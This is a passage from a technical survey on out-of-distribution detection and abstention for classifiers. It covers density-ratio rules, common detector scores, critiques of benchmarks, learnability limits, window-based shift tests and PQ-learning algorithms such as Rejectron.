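Both densities cover the whole stream, so there is no need to separate ID from OOD inputs. By Bayes' theorem, their ratio equals the odds that the answer to x is right, multiplied by a constant. Ranking inputs by this ratio is therefore equivalent to ranking them by the true probability of error. The ideal selector is the one Chow described, and only the method of estimating it is new.

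Standard distance scores measure how far an input lies from the training examples. Heng and Soh instead measure its distance to the nearest training examples that the classifier gets right and to the nearest that it gets wrong. Their score is higher when the input is closer to the correctly classified examples. They prove that this score approximates the best ranking of inputs as the number of examples grows, under conditions on the densities and the number of neighbours. The proof requires examples drawn from the densities that apply in use, but the examples here come from the training data. The method therefore relies on errors occurring in similar regions before and after a shift. It also needs enough errors on the labelled examples, so a network that fits its training set perfectly would require separate labelled data.

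In the main test, they used the image-and-text model CLIP on ImageNet and six shifted versions such as sketches and corrupted images. The classes stayed the same. Lower values again mean fewer errors among answers, averaged over coverage:

| Score | CLIP on images | Product reviews, familiar and new users |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 8.43% | 13.9% |
| Distance to all training examples | 9.83% | 21.3% |
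| Distance to right and wrong examples | 5.89% | 14.2% |
| Margin | 5.67% | 14.1% |
| Right-and-wrong distance plus margin | 5.01% | 13.8% |

On images, distance became much more useful once it distinguished examples the model had classified correctly from those it had misclassified. Similarity to past mistakes was a better guide than general unfamiliarity. But most of the total improvement came from replacing the MSP with the margin, and on product reviews the combined score was hardly better than the MSP.

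### Testing detectors on the classifier's errors

A detector meant to prevent wrong answers should be evaluated on how well it prevents them. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that research on OOD detection usually fails to do this. Papers often say they aim to prevent classifier errors, but then test whether the method can separate a dataset labelled familiar from one labelled as outliers. That test rewards a method for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. It is also unclear what should count as an outlier when a change in the input leaves the class the same. If a classifier has learned to tell apes from bears, a photograph of an ape from a breed absent from the training data could be called familiar or unfamiliar, but the classifier's answer is either right or wrong.

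Jaeger and colleagues also criticise tests, such as AUROC, that measure only how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. A method that changes the classifier itself could make it less accurate by adding errors that are easy to detect, and so get a higher AUROC. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, which depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks its answers.

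Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, applies this measure to methods from several research fields that had rarely been compared. It includes corrupted images, unseen classes, and new varieties of known classes, with data from Camelyon17 and camera traps, among others. Plain MSP was the best method overall. This is consistent with the two-term rule, because the benchmark penalises only errors and many of its shifts leave the classes unchanged. The result shows that a method can separate datasets well without predicting errors better than confidence does.

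### When the density ratio should count

The two costs lead to the same kind of rule once we include the chance that an answer to an OOD input is right. Let e(x) be the probability that the model's answer is wrong if x comes from the OOD distribution. With c as the cost of abstaining and π as the share of OOD inputs, Chow's rule for the whole stream is

abstain if (1 − p(x)) + π/(1 − π) × d(x) × (e(x) − c) > c

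For an unseen class, e(x) is 1, and the rule reduces to the two-term rule derived above. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) stays the same, so e(x) equals 1 − p(x). The density ratio then cancels, and the rule depends only on the probability of error.

Suppose c is 0.05, 20% of photographs are OOD, and the software has a confidence of 98% in a photograph with a density ratio of 2. If the OOD photographs show unknown species, the left side is 0.02 + 0.25 × 2 × 0.95 = 0.495, so the software should abstain. If they come from a new camera and e(x) is 2%, the left side is 0.02 − 0.25 × 2 × 0.03 = 0.005, so it should answer, even though the confidence and the density ratio are the same.

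A selective predictor therefore needs OOD detection in the strict sense when every answer to an OOD input incurs a penalty. This holds for inputs from unseen classes. It may also hold for a hospital that has approved a model only for adults and counts any answer about a child as a breach, even if the diagnosis is right. A perfectly calibrated classifier would still need OOD detection, because its probabilities describe only the training distribution.

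When only wrong answers matter and the classes stay the same, the predictor needs a good estimate of its own probability of error. An input's unfamiliarity can help only by indicating where the network's confidence may be wrong.

The density ratio can also mislead. At the site where the background matches the species only half the time, photographs in which background and shape agree are less common than in the training data. Their density ratio is 0.57, which makes them look familiar, but the otter and marten model makes far more errors on them than it did before.

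## What out-of-distribution detectors measure and where they fail

The optimal rule for abstaining uses the density ratio, but nobody can estimate that ratio from in-distribution (ID) data alone. Most detectors replace the ratio with a score computed from a trained network. This works to the extent that inputs with a high density ratio also get a high score.

### Four common scores

Let f_c(x) be the raw score, or logit, that a network gives class c for input x, and let e(x) be the network's features for x, the vector that the last layer turns into logits. In each formula below, a higher value means a less familiar input.

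| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP), reversed | 1 − max over c of [ exp f_c(x) / Σ_k exp f_k(x) ] |
| Energy | −ln Σ_c exp f_c(x) |
| Mahalanobis distance | min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c) |
| Negative log-likelihood | −ln p(x) |

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) both give a confidence of 98.7%. The energy score also depends on the overall level of the logits. It is −10.0 for the first set and −5.0 for the second, and the higher score marks the second input as less familiar.

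In the Mahalanobis distance, μ_c is the mean of the training features of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features around those means. Directions in which the training features vary more get less weight. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a point two units from the mean has a score of 2²/4 = 1 if it lies in the first direction and 2²/0.25 = 16 if it lies in the second.

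The last score comes from a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs without using labels and estimates the density p(x).

The tests below use AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC here is the chance that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random ID one. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and an FPR@95 of 95%.

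### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that classifiers of a very common type, ReLU networks, become more confident as inputs move farther from the training data. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

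Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that has left one cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many, the ray must end up in a region that it never leaves. From there on, each logit follows a straight line:

f_c(αx) = α × s_c + a_c

If class k has the largest slope, its lead over any other class c is α(s_k − s_c) + (a_k − a_c), which grows without limit. The softmax confidence in class k is

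1 / (1 + the sum over the other classes of exp(−lead))

and this tends to 1. With two classes, slopes of 0.3 and 0.1, and constants of 0 and 1, the lead is 0.2α − 1. The network is undecided at α = 5, 73% confident at α = 10 and 99.99% confident at α = 50.

The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical linear parts in the final region. Temperature scaling does not help, because it divides the gap between the largest logit and the others by a constant, so the gap still grows. The energy score fails in the same way whenever the largest logit slope is positive. The Mahalanobis distance usually increases along the ray, because the features also become linear in α.

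Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore took images of random noise and scaled each one up until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was 8.1. They then projected the images back into the valid range, and the network's confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of them.

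The effect is milder on real photographs. The same network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. This drop was too small to be much use for detection, with an FPR@95 of 78%.

Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by including noise images in training and penalising the network's confidence on them. At each step, they first altered the noise, within a fixed limit, to make the network as confident as possible. The FPR@95 for house numbers fell from 78% to 12%, and the error on ordinary test images did not rise. The FPR@95 for CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like CIFAR-10 images, stayed at 71%. This training can therefore lower confidence on inputs far from the training data without improving the detection of unseen classes close to it.

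### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

A raccoon dog looks much more like a badger than like noise, so the reserve needs a detector for the nearby kind of input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that scores from an ordinary classifier cannot do this reliably. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training on ID classes gives a network a reason to learn only the features that separate those classes.
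2. No score computed from the features or logits can recover information that the features lack.
3. Logit scores measure doubt about which known label is right, and feature scores measure distance from the training features. Neither quantity is the probability that the input comes from another distribution.
4. Larger models, more data and combinations of scores do not change what the scores measure.

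They conclude that some detection errors will remain however much researchers refine these scores.

As evidence that a network's features can lack the information needed to detect new classes, Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network was about 95% accurate on its own classes, but its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. Networks with only two or three classes are an extreme case, because a network trained on a thousand classes has to learn many more features.

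They therefore also tested ImageNet networks. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so their label is doubtful even though they come from the training distribution. Logit scores separated these photographs from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks also gave pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, about the same confidence as ID images.

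Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, the average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the MSP and above 60% for the energy score and two other logit scores. Larger models did clearly better. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from unseen classes, the MSP wrongly accepted 83% of images with the smallest network and 56% with the largest, which had learned from a huge unlabelled image collection.

A language model trained on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, did even worse. A detector using logit scores accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a similar collection based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three answers, so many of those examples may have been safe to accept.

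### The gap to an oracle

To estimate how well a network's features distinguish ID from OOD inputs, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both. They call this classifier an oracle because no ordinary detector has access to such examples. Even with the largest network, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. They describe the remaining error as irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it. The best of six standard scores performed much worse than the oracle at every model size.

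Much of the gap came from directions in feature space irrelevant to the particular OOD data. When Li and colleagues kept only as many principal components as worked best for each OOD dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But components chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

The oracle may also exaggerate what a general detector could achieve. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, trained some linear detectors on network features using other images from the test OOD dataset, as the oracle does, and others using only different OOD datasets. For comparison, they introduced VarRatio, a score that needs no OOD data and has no constant to tune. If d_c is the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c, VarRatio is the logarithm of the smallest d_c minus the logarithm of the variance of all the d_c.

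| AUROC | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear detector, trained on the OOD dataset in the test | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Linear detector, trained on other OOD datasets | 0.917 | 0.747 |
| VarRatio | 0.891 | 0.808 |

Most of the linear detector's advantage came from recognising a particular dataset. On CIFAR-100, training on other OOD datasets worked worse than using no OOD data. These results suggest that the useful directions differ between OOD datasets, but they also make the gap to the oracle a poor measure of how much better a general detector could be. The common practice of tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate results in this way.

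The argument also applies to ensembles. Their members disagree where the training data leave the right function uncertain, and Li and colleagues point out that this disagreement shrinks as ID data accumulate, even though those data include no examples of the unseen classes.

### Why the best density model may not be the best detector

A generative model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, but the density ratio also depends on how probable the input is under the other distribution.

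Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID inputs that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs that follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The ratio of OOD density to ID density is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best detector flags the largest values. A detector that uses a perfect model of the ID density instead flags the values farthest from 0 in either direction. It ranks x = −3 as more likely to be OOD than x = 2, although the density ratio is 0.0003 at −3 and 7.4 at 2.

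Now suppose the model is N(μ,1) and we can choose μ. Setting μ = 0 fits the ID data best and gives an AUROC of 0.855. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the fit gets worse, but the AUROC rises towards 0.921, the highest possible, because the largest values of x become the least probable under the model.

The example relies on knowing where the OOD inputs lie. If they followed N(−2,1) instead, the AUROC would still be 0.855 for μ = 0 but would fall to 0.079 for the model that did best before. Someone who does not know the direction of the shift has good reason to keep the accurate model. This is consistent with the earlier theorem that no method trained only on ID data can be close to optimal for every OOD distribution.

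Similar conflicts occur with real images. Li and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each class of ImageNet features, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the estimated covariance with a generic one. As the fit worsened, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, failed badly at detecting textures because it could reconstruct them well without having trained on them.

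Density can also reflect distinctions that nobody cares about. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, spread evenly over 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. A model of breed frequencies gives each dog breed one-hundredth the probability of each cat breed, so a detector based on that density rates every dog as more likely to be out-of-distribution than any cat.

### Training with outliers

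If ID data alone do not say which directions matter, a developer can supply examples of what to reject. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

average loss on ID examples + α × average loss of predicting equal probabilities on outliers

The second term penalises the network for favouring any class on the outlier images. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 this way, with a large set of other photographs as outliers, and compared it with one trained by ordinary ERM.

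Detection improved on most of the six datasets with unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs. However, accuracy fell on ordinary test images, and it fell by more than 10% under covariate shift, both on corrupted images and on photographs of the same classes from other collections. A reserve that expects new species might accept this, but one about to install new cameras would get fewer right answers.

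Adding an explicit "something else" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### When detection is learnable at all

Learning theory can state precisely the assumptions that OOD detection requires. In the usual set-up, an algorithm trains only on ID examples and then has to separate ID from OOD inputs in a mixture. Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is often impossible. For instance, if some inputs can come from either distribution, no rule can classify all of them correctly.

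Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that OOD detection can be impossible even when the in-distribution (ID) and OOD distributions never produce the same input. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of such distributions, and an input very close to a training example may be ID in one pair and OOD in another.

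Their positive results need further assumptions. In the table, "learnable" means that the error approaches the minimum as the sample grows. The last column also requires that a known number of examples be enough for every permitted pair of distributions.

| Assumption | Learnable | With a known sample size |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs never coincide | No | No |
| They are always more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has bounded size |
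| They never coincide, and one of the densities varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has bounded size |
| They never coincide, and the ID region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No |

When ID and OOD inputs are always more than τ apart, a simple algorithm can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. No OOD input is that close to a training example, so the algorithm never accepts one. As the training sample grows, the accepted region covers nearly all ID inputs.

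The number of examples needed can still be enormous. If it takes 10 balls of radius τ to span the ID region in each direction, it takes roughly 100 to cover it in two dimensions and 10¹⁰⁰ in a hundred. Using a network's features instead of pixels reduces the number needed, but then the separation has to exist among the features, and it did not for the dogs and cats.

Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that detectors may work on benchmarks because real data often have such convenient properties, which worst-case theorems ignore. Before a new species arrives, the reserve cannot check whether it will be far enough from the known ones.

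### Errors in the benchmarks

Some apparent failures come from the test data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test labelled memos as OOD, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector's sample of familiar documents included them. The benchmark therefore counted it as an error when the detector correctly scored memos as familiar.

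After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. The AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937. The same correction worked on newsgroup posts.

Balachandran also proposed a warning sign for such leaks, which is that a classifier trained with the labels separates the supposed OOD class almost perfectly while every detector without labels has an AUROC below 0.65. In 52 controlled tests on image networks, this sign appeared in 18 of 20 settings with deliberate leaks and in one of 32 clean settings. Among 24 standard benchmark pairs, it appeared only for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where the classes are hard to tell apart even without a leak. This kind of leak therefore does not explain the weak results on the usual benchmarks.

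A more widespread flaw is that OOD datasets include images of the classes the model was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that such images made up most of some popular OOD datasets for ImageNet. When a detector correctly accepts one, this counts as a false positive and raises its measured FPR@95. The group released NINCO, a set of unseen classes that they had checked by hand.

### What the best detectors achieve

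The argument of Li and colleagues is strongest for networks whose features come only from the ID labels. Many current detectors use networks with much broader training. CLIP, for example, learned to match images with captions, so it has features for many things outside any one list of classes. A detector can compare an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, called negative labels:

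familiarity = Σ over known names of exp(similarity/0.01) / Σ over all names of exp(similarity/0.01)

Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to "badger" and 0.30 to "raccoon dog", and no other name comes close. If "badger" is a known class and "raccoon dog" is a negative label, the familiarity is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, so the detector would probably flag the photograph. It would not flag it if no negative label resembled a raccoon dog.

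*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for an improved method of this kind. With ImageNet as the ID data, the method's FPR@95 was 18% on textures and 61% on NINCO. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it was 0% on handwritten digits and 37% on CIFAR-100. On such tests, detection is close to solved for very different inputs but not for similar classes.

Ordinary classifiers with broad pretraining can do better on NINCO. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) combined eight such classifiers with 21 detectors and also tested eight image-and-text models. Its own test set comes from the ImageNet validation images. A recent re-labelling left 2,597 of the 50,000 images without a class, and annotators confirmed that 655 of these showed something identifiable outside ImageNet's classes. One of them, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish.

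No combination had an FPR@95 below 51% on these images. The best supervised detectors had an FPR@95 3.8 times lower on NINCO, so they wrongly accepted at most about a quarter of its images. The new test set is deliberately difficult, since every image in it had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet.

Detectors may succeed on other test sets partly because the classifiers saw similar images in training. Several of the classifiers had trained on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than ImageNet and has many more classes. Li and colleagues noticed that such training sharply improved detection on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21k, but hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet. Users benefit if their new inputs belong to classes in ImageNet-21k, but the improvement is weak evidence that detectors would work on kinds of input that no earlier dataset contained.

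A related criticism is that detectors merely find the ID images that a classifier gets wrong. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested this with 56 models and 21 detectors. The MSP was much worse at separating OOD images from misclassified ID images than from correctly classified ones. Two methods that use richer information from the features did almost equally well in both cases. The third premise of Li and colleagues therefore fits the MSP better than it fits detectors in general.

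Uncertainty about the label can also be the right thing to measure for selective prediction. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), which measures this uncertainty, performed well in the FD-Shifts benchmark.

### Shifts that no test of single inputs can reveal

Better features would not help with some shifts, because the change does not show in any individual input.

One of these is concept shift with unchanged inputs, as when the reserve's staff started recording hybrid cats as domestic cats. Any score computed from a photograph has the same distribution before and after the change, so every detector has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

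Out-of-distribution detectors can also miss errors on a minority group already present in the training data. If waterbirds on land make up 1% of the photographs both in training and in use, there is no shift and the density ratio is 1 everywhere. A detector of rare inputs might flag some of these photographs, but a network that relies on the background may give them features much like those of landbirds. The remedies are methods that address the groups directly, such as group DRO or training a new last layer on balanced data.

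The last case is drift in how often familiar inputs occur. Suppose the share of foggy photographs rises from 10% to 30%, and each one looks like those in the training data. Even a detector that recognises fog perfectly can separate the old stream from the new one with an AUROC of only 0.6 when it scores one photograph at a time.

A group of photographs contains much more information than a single one. Suppose the staff sound an alarm when at least 10 of 50 photographs are foggy. If the photographs are independent, there is a 2.5% chance of a false alarm under the old conditions and a 96% chance of detecting the new ones.

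### Testing a window of inputs

The reserve may not know in advance that it should count fog. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, count how many inputs a selective classifier would answer. Their method adapts Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier threshold, which guarantees an error rate, but it needs no labels because it bounds coverage instead of error.

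Before use, the method takes a large sample of in-distribution inputs and ten target coverages spread between 10% and 100%. For each target, it finds a confidence threshold θ_j and a lower bound b_j on the true coverage at that threshold. Each bound holds with high probability.

In use, the method takes the latest k inputs, called a window, and computes the share ĉ_j whose confidence reaches each threshold. It then averages the shortfalls:

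V = (1/10) × Σ_j max(0, b_j − ĉ_j)

If the distribution has not changed, V should be close to zero. The method raises an alarm when a t-test finds V significantly above zero.

This can detect the shift at the site where the background matches the species only half the time, and where both the confidence threshold and the density ratio gave misleading results. The otter and marten model's coverage fell from 88% to 50% there, so in a window of 50 photographs it would answer about 25 instead of about 44.

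Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet networks with noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and two sets of difficult natural images. The table gives the AUROC for separating shifted from unshifted windows for one network. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the full distribution of each class's probability with that of the ID sample, while the last method compares only the average MSP. ImageNet-O contains images from unseen classes that researchers selected because a network was confident about them.

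| Window size | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts: coverage | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| All shifts: Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| All shifts: average MSP | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-O: coverage | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-O: Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-O: average MSP | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

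On ImageNet-O, the average maximum softmax probability (MSP) was useless for separating the windows even with 1,000 images, while coverage separated them almost perfectly from 50 images onwards. Coverage was normal at the most lenient threshold and fell furthest below its target when that target was about 40%. Very confident answers had become rarer, but the average MSP had hardly changed.

The method is also fast, because it stores only ten thresholds and ten bounds. With a million reference images, it made a decision in less than a millisecond, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test took 95 seconds.

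Coverage measured over a short window is noisy. At a true coverage of 50%, the coverage in a window of ten has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so shortfalls often occur by chance. Near-identical frames add to the problem, and a burst of 50 photographs of one badger in fog could easily trigger a false alarm.

An alarm does not identify which photographs to reject, and it can go off when accuracy has not fallen. The detector can also miss a harmful shift, because V counts only shortfalls and stays at zero when a shift makes the network more confident, even if the confident answers are wrong.

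Comparing the full distribution of confidence scores would catch such a rise but would still miss some shifts. If raccoon dogs displace badgers and their photographs receive the same distribution of scores, the comparison shows no change, whatever the size of the window. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that almost any single-number score has this limitation, because probability can move between inputs with equal scores without changing the distribution of scores.

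One proposed detector adds noise to an input, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and compares the result with the original using several similarity measures at several noise levels. It performed as well as or better than existing detectors, and its measurements also helped identify the type of shift. Knowing the type would help the reserve decide whether to clean a lens or collect labels for a new species.

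## When detecting unfamiliar inputs reduces error more than better training

A developer with limited time can work on a detector for unfamiliar inputs or on the model itself. Some people argue that the detector matters more than lowering training error. This is often trivially true, because many large networks already fit every training example and have no training error left to remove. A fairer version compares the detector with lowering error on held-out in-distribution (ID) data. The claim is then that abstaining on flagged inputs reduces the error rate among a deployed system's answers by more than better training would.

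### What a learner can guarantee on arbitrary inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) studied what guarantees are possible for a learning algorithm when the test inputs can be anything, including inputs chosen by an adversary who has studied the model. They assumed that the true labelling rule stays the same, as in covariate shift, and belongs to a known class with limited VC dimension.

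They show that no learner can guarantee low error in this setting unless it may abstain and also sees the test inputs without their labels. It needs to abstain because the training data may not determine the labels of other inputs. For example, if every training example is the same photograph, its label leaves the labels of all other photographs open. It needs the unlabelled test inputs because almost every trained model gets some input wrong, and an adversary who finds such an input can fill the test set with copies of it. Each copy may look normal by itself, so a rule that judges inputs one at a time can miss the repetition.

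In their example, the true rule labels points on a line 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. Suppose the training points with label 1 run from 4 to 6, and the nearest points with label 0 are at 3 and 8. The interval must then start between 3 and 4 and end between 6 and 8. A learner that rejects points in those two ranges and labels all others makes no errors.

If every training point has the label 0, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training points. The learner can't reject all the gaps, because together they cover the line. But it can count the unlabelled test points in each gap, reject the gaps that contain more than k of them, and predict 0 elsewhere. The true interval contains no training point, so it fits inside a single gap, and the learner makes at most k errors.

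With 10,000 training points, 10,000 test points and k = 100, the learner makes errors on at most 1% of the test points. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 100 test points each. An average gap contains about 1/10,000 of the training distribution's probability, so a learner that rejects 100 average gaps rejects about 1% of ordinary inputs. If an adversary crowds the test points into the widest gaps, the learner rejects about 6%. A smaller k would allow fewer errors but more rejections.

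Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of guarantee PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. With high probability, a PQ learner must achieve

P(not answered) + Q(answered and wrong) ≤ ε

The first term counts rejections under P because no learner can limit them under Q. If Q contained only new species, the learner should reject everything. The rejection rate under Q can exceed the rate under P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q.

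### How Rejectron works

Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends the counting of gaps to any class of rules for which ERM is possible:

1. Train a predictor h by ERM on the labelled examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on at most a share ε of the test inputs, stop. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

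In the interval example with no positive labels, h predicts 0 everywhere. Each c is an interval inside the gap with the most test points, so each round rejects the test points in one gap.

The second step needs only ERM, although ERM alone gives no protection under shift. The learner builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training example and one copy of each remaining test input, and gives each of these test inputs the opposite of h's label. The rule with the fewest errors on this dataset agrees with h on the training examples and contradicts it on as many test inputs as possible, and the learner rejects the test inputs where the two disagree.

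The error guarantee follows from the stopping condition. The true rule also agrees with h on every training example. If the unrejected inputs that h gets wrong made up more than a share ε of the test inputs, the true rule would be a suitable c, and the algorithm would continue. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training example, and with so few rounds it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from P.

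For n training examples, n test inputs and VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ the rejection rate under P is at most ε and the error rate under Q is at most 2ε, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 9.9%, so the guarantee allows errors on almost a fifth of the test inputs. No learner can improve on the rate √(d/n) by more than a logarithmic factor, whereas the rate without a shift is about d/n. The guarantee weakens further if no rule in the class is perfect. When the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below 3.5%.

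In a small experiment, they trained classifiers on eight lower-case handwritten letters. They replaced half of one test set with capitals, and half of another with slightly altered copies of images that the classifier got wrong. A simplified version of their method trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejected images that it classified as test images. At a suitable threshold, the method had low error on both test sets and rejected few ordinary lower-case letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that uses no test inputs, had an error rate below 1% with the capitals but failed on the altered copies. Unlabelled test inputs were therefore essential for handling the adversarial copies, but not for this natural shift to capitals.

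Many systems have to answer before they see a batch of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a system can review its answers later, for instance once a day. The reserve could run the method on a whole season's photographs before adding any labels to its records.

### A bound with a term for shift and a term for data

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on abstention. A wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs α. Their learner considers every rule that fits the training labels and works out how much its answers would cost if that rule were the true one. It then abstains in the way that makes the largest of these costs as small as possible. The expected loss per test input is at most

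α × TV(P, Q) + 2d × lg(3n)/n

where lg is the logarithm to base 2. In the earlier example where 30% of next year's photographs come from night cameras, TV is 0.3. With α = 0.1 and d = 10, the terms are:

| Examples n | Shift term | Sample term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.231 | 0.261 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.0036 | 0.034 |
| 200,000 | 0.030 | 0.0019 | 0.032 |

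Doubling the data lowers the sum by 40% (about 0.11) at 1,000 examples, but by only 5% (less than 0.002) at 100,000. Abstention lowers the sum by 0.27 at every sample size, because without it the general bound on how far a shift can move the risk gives 0.30 for the first term instead of 0.03.

The predictor in this theorem already has zero training error, so fitting the training set better could not reduce the remaining loss. The theorem also assumes that the labelling rule does not change, that the class contains it, and that the learner has as many unlabelled test inputs as training examples. The table uses a tiny VC dimension of 10. For a large network, the second term would exceed 1 at any of these sample sizes, so the table illustrates how the two terms behave and does not predict a real system's error.

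The shift term can also exaggerate the value of abstention. Kalai and Kanade give the example of training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and test inputs spread evenly between 0 and ½. The total variation distance is ½, but inputs between 0 and ½ also occur in training and are only twice as likely in testing, so the error rate can at most double. With α = 0.1 and an error of 1% under P, a model that always answers has a loss of at most 0.02, while the shift term alone is 0.05.

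A tighter version of their bound handles this case. For any k ≥ 1, the expected loss is at most

α × D_k + k × 2d × lg(3n)/n, with D_k = Σ max(Q(x) − k × P(x), 0)

In the example, D₂ is zero, so only the sample term remains, and doubling the data nearly halves the bound. For the night photographs, D_k is 0.3 for every k, because they had probability zero in training. Abstaining therefore helps most on inputs that the training data hardly cover, while more training data can be enough when familiar inputs just become more common.

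The learner in this theorem abstains based on whether the rules that fit the training data disagree about an input. If they all label a strange photograph "deer", the learner does not abstain, but an ordinary OOD detector might flag the photograph. The theorem therefore does not show that such a detector would achieve the bound.

### Faster algorithms and sequential decisions

Exact ERM is computationally hard even for many simple classes of rules. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) gave the first efficient PQ algorithms for standard training distributions such as the Gaussian. Their method repeatedly finds and rejects regions where almost all the test inputs are outliers. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) gave much faster algorithms for several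 classes and allowed the labelling rule to differ between training and test. Their error bound includes the best achievable training error divided by the permitted rejection rate. Suppose the best rule in training is wrong on 0.1% of inputs in both training and test. A learner that may reject 5% of ordinary inputs is then guaranteed an error of at most about 4.1%, roughly forty times the rule's error.

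Some assumption about the training distribution seems unavoidable. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without one, rejecting individual inputs is computationally no harder than the apparently easier task of accepting or rejecting a whole test set. Both tasks are believed to be intractable even for linear classifiers. They become tractable for linear classifiers if, before seeing the test set, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses.

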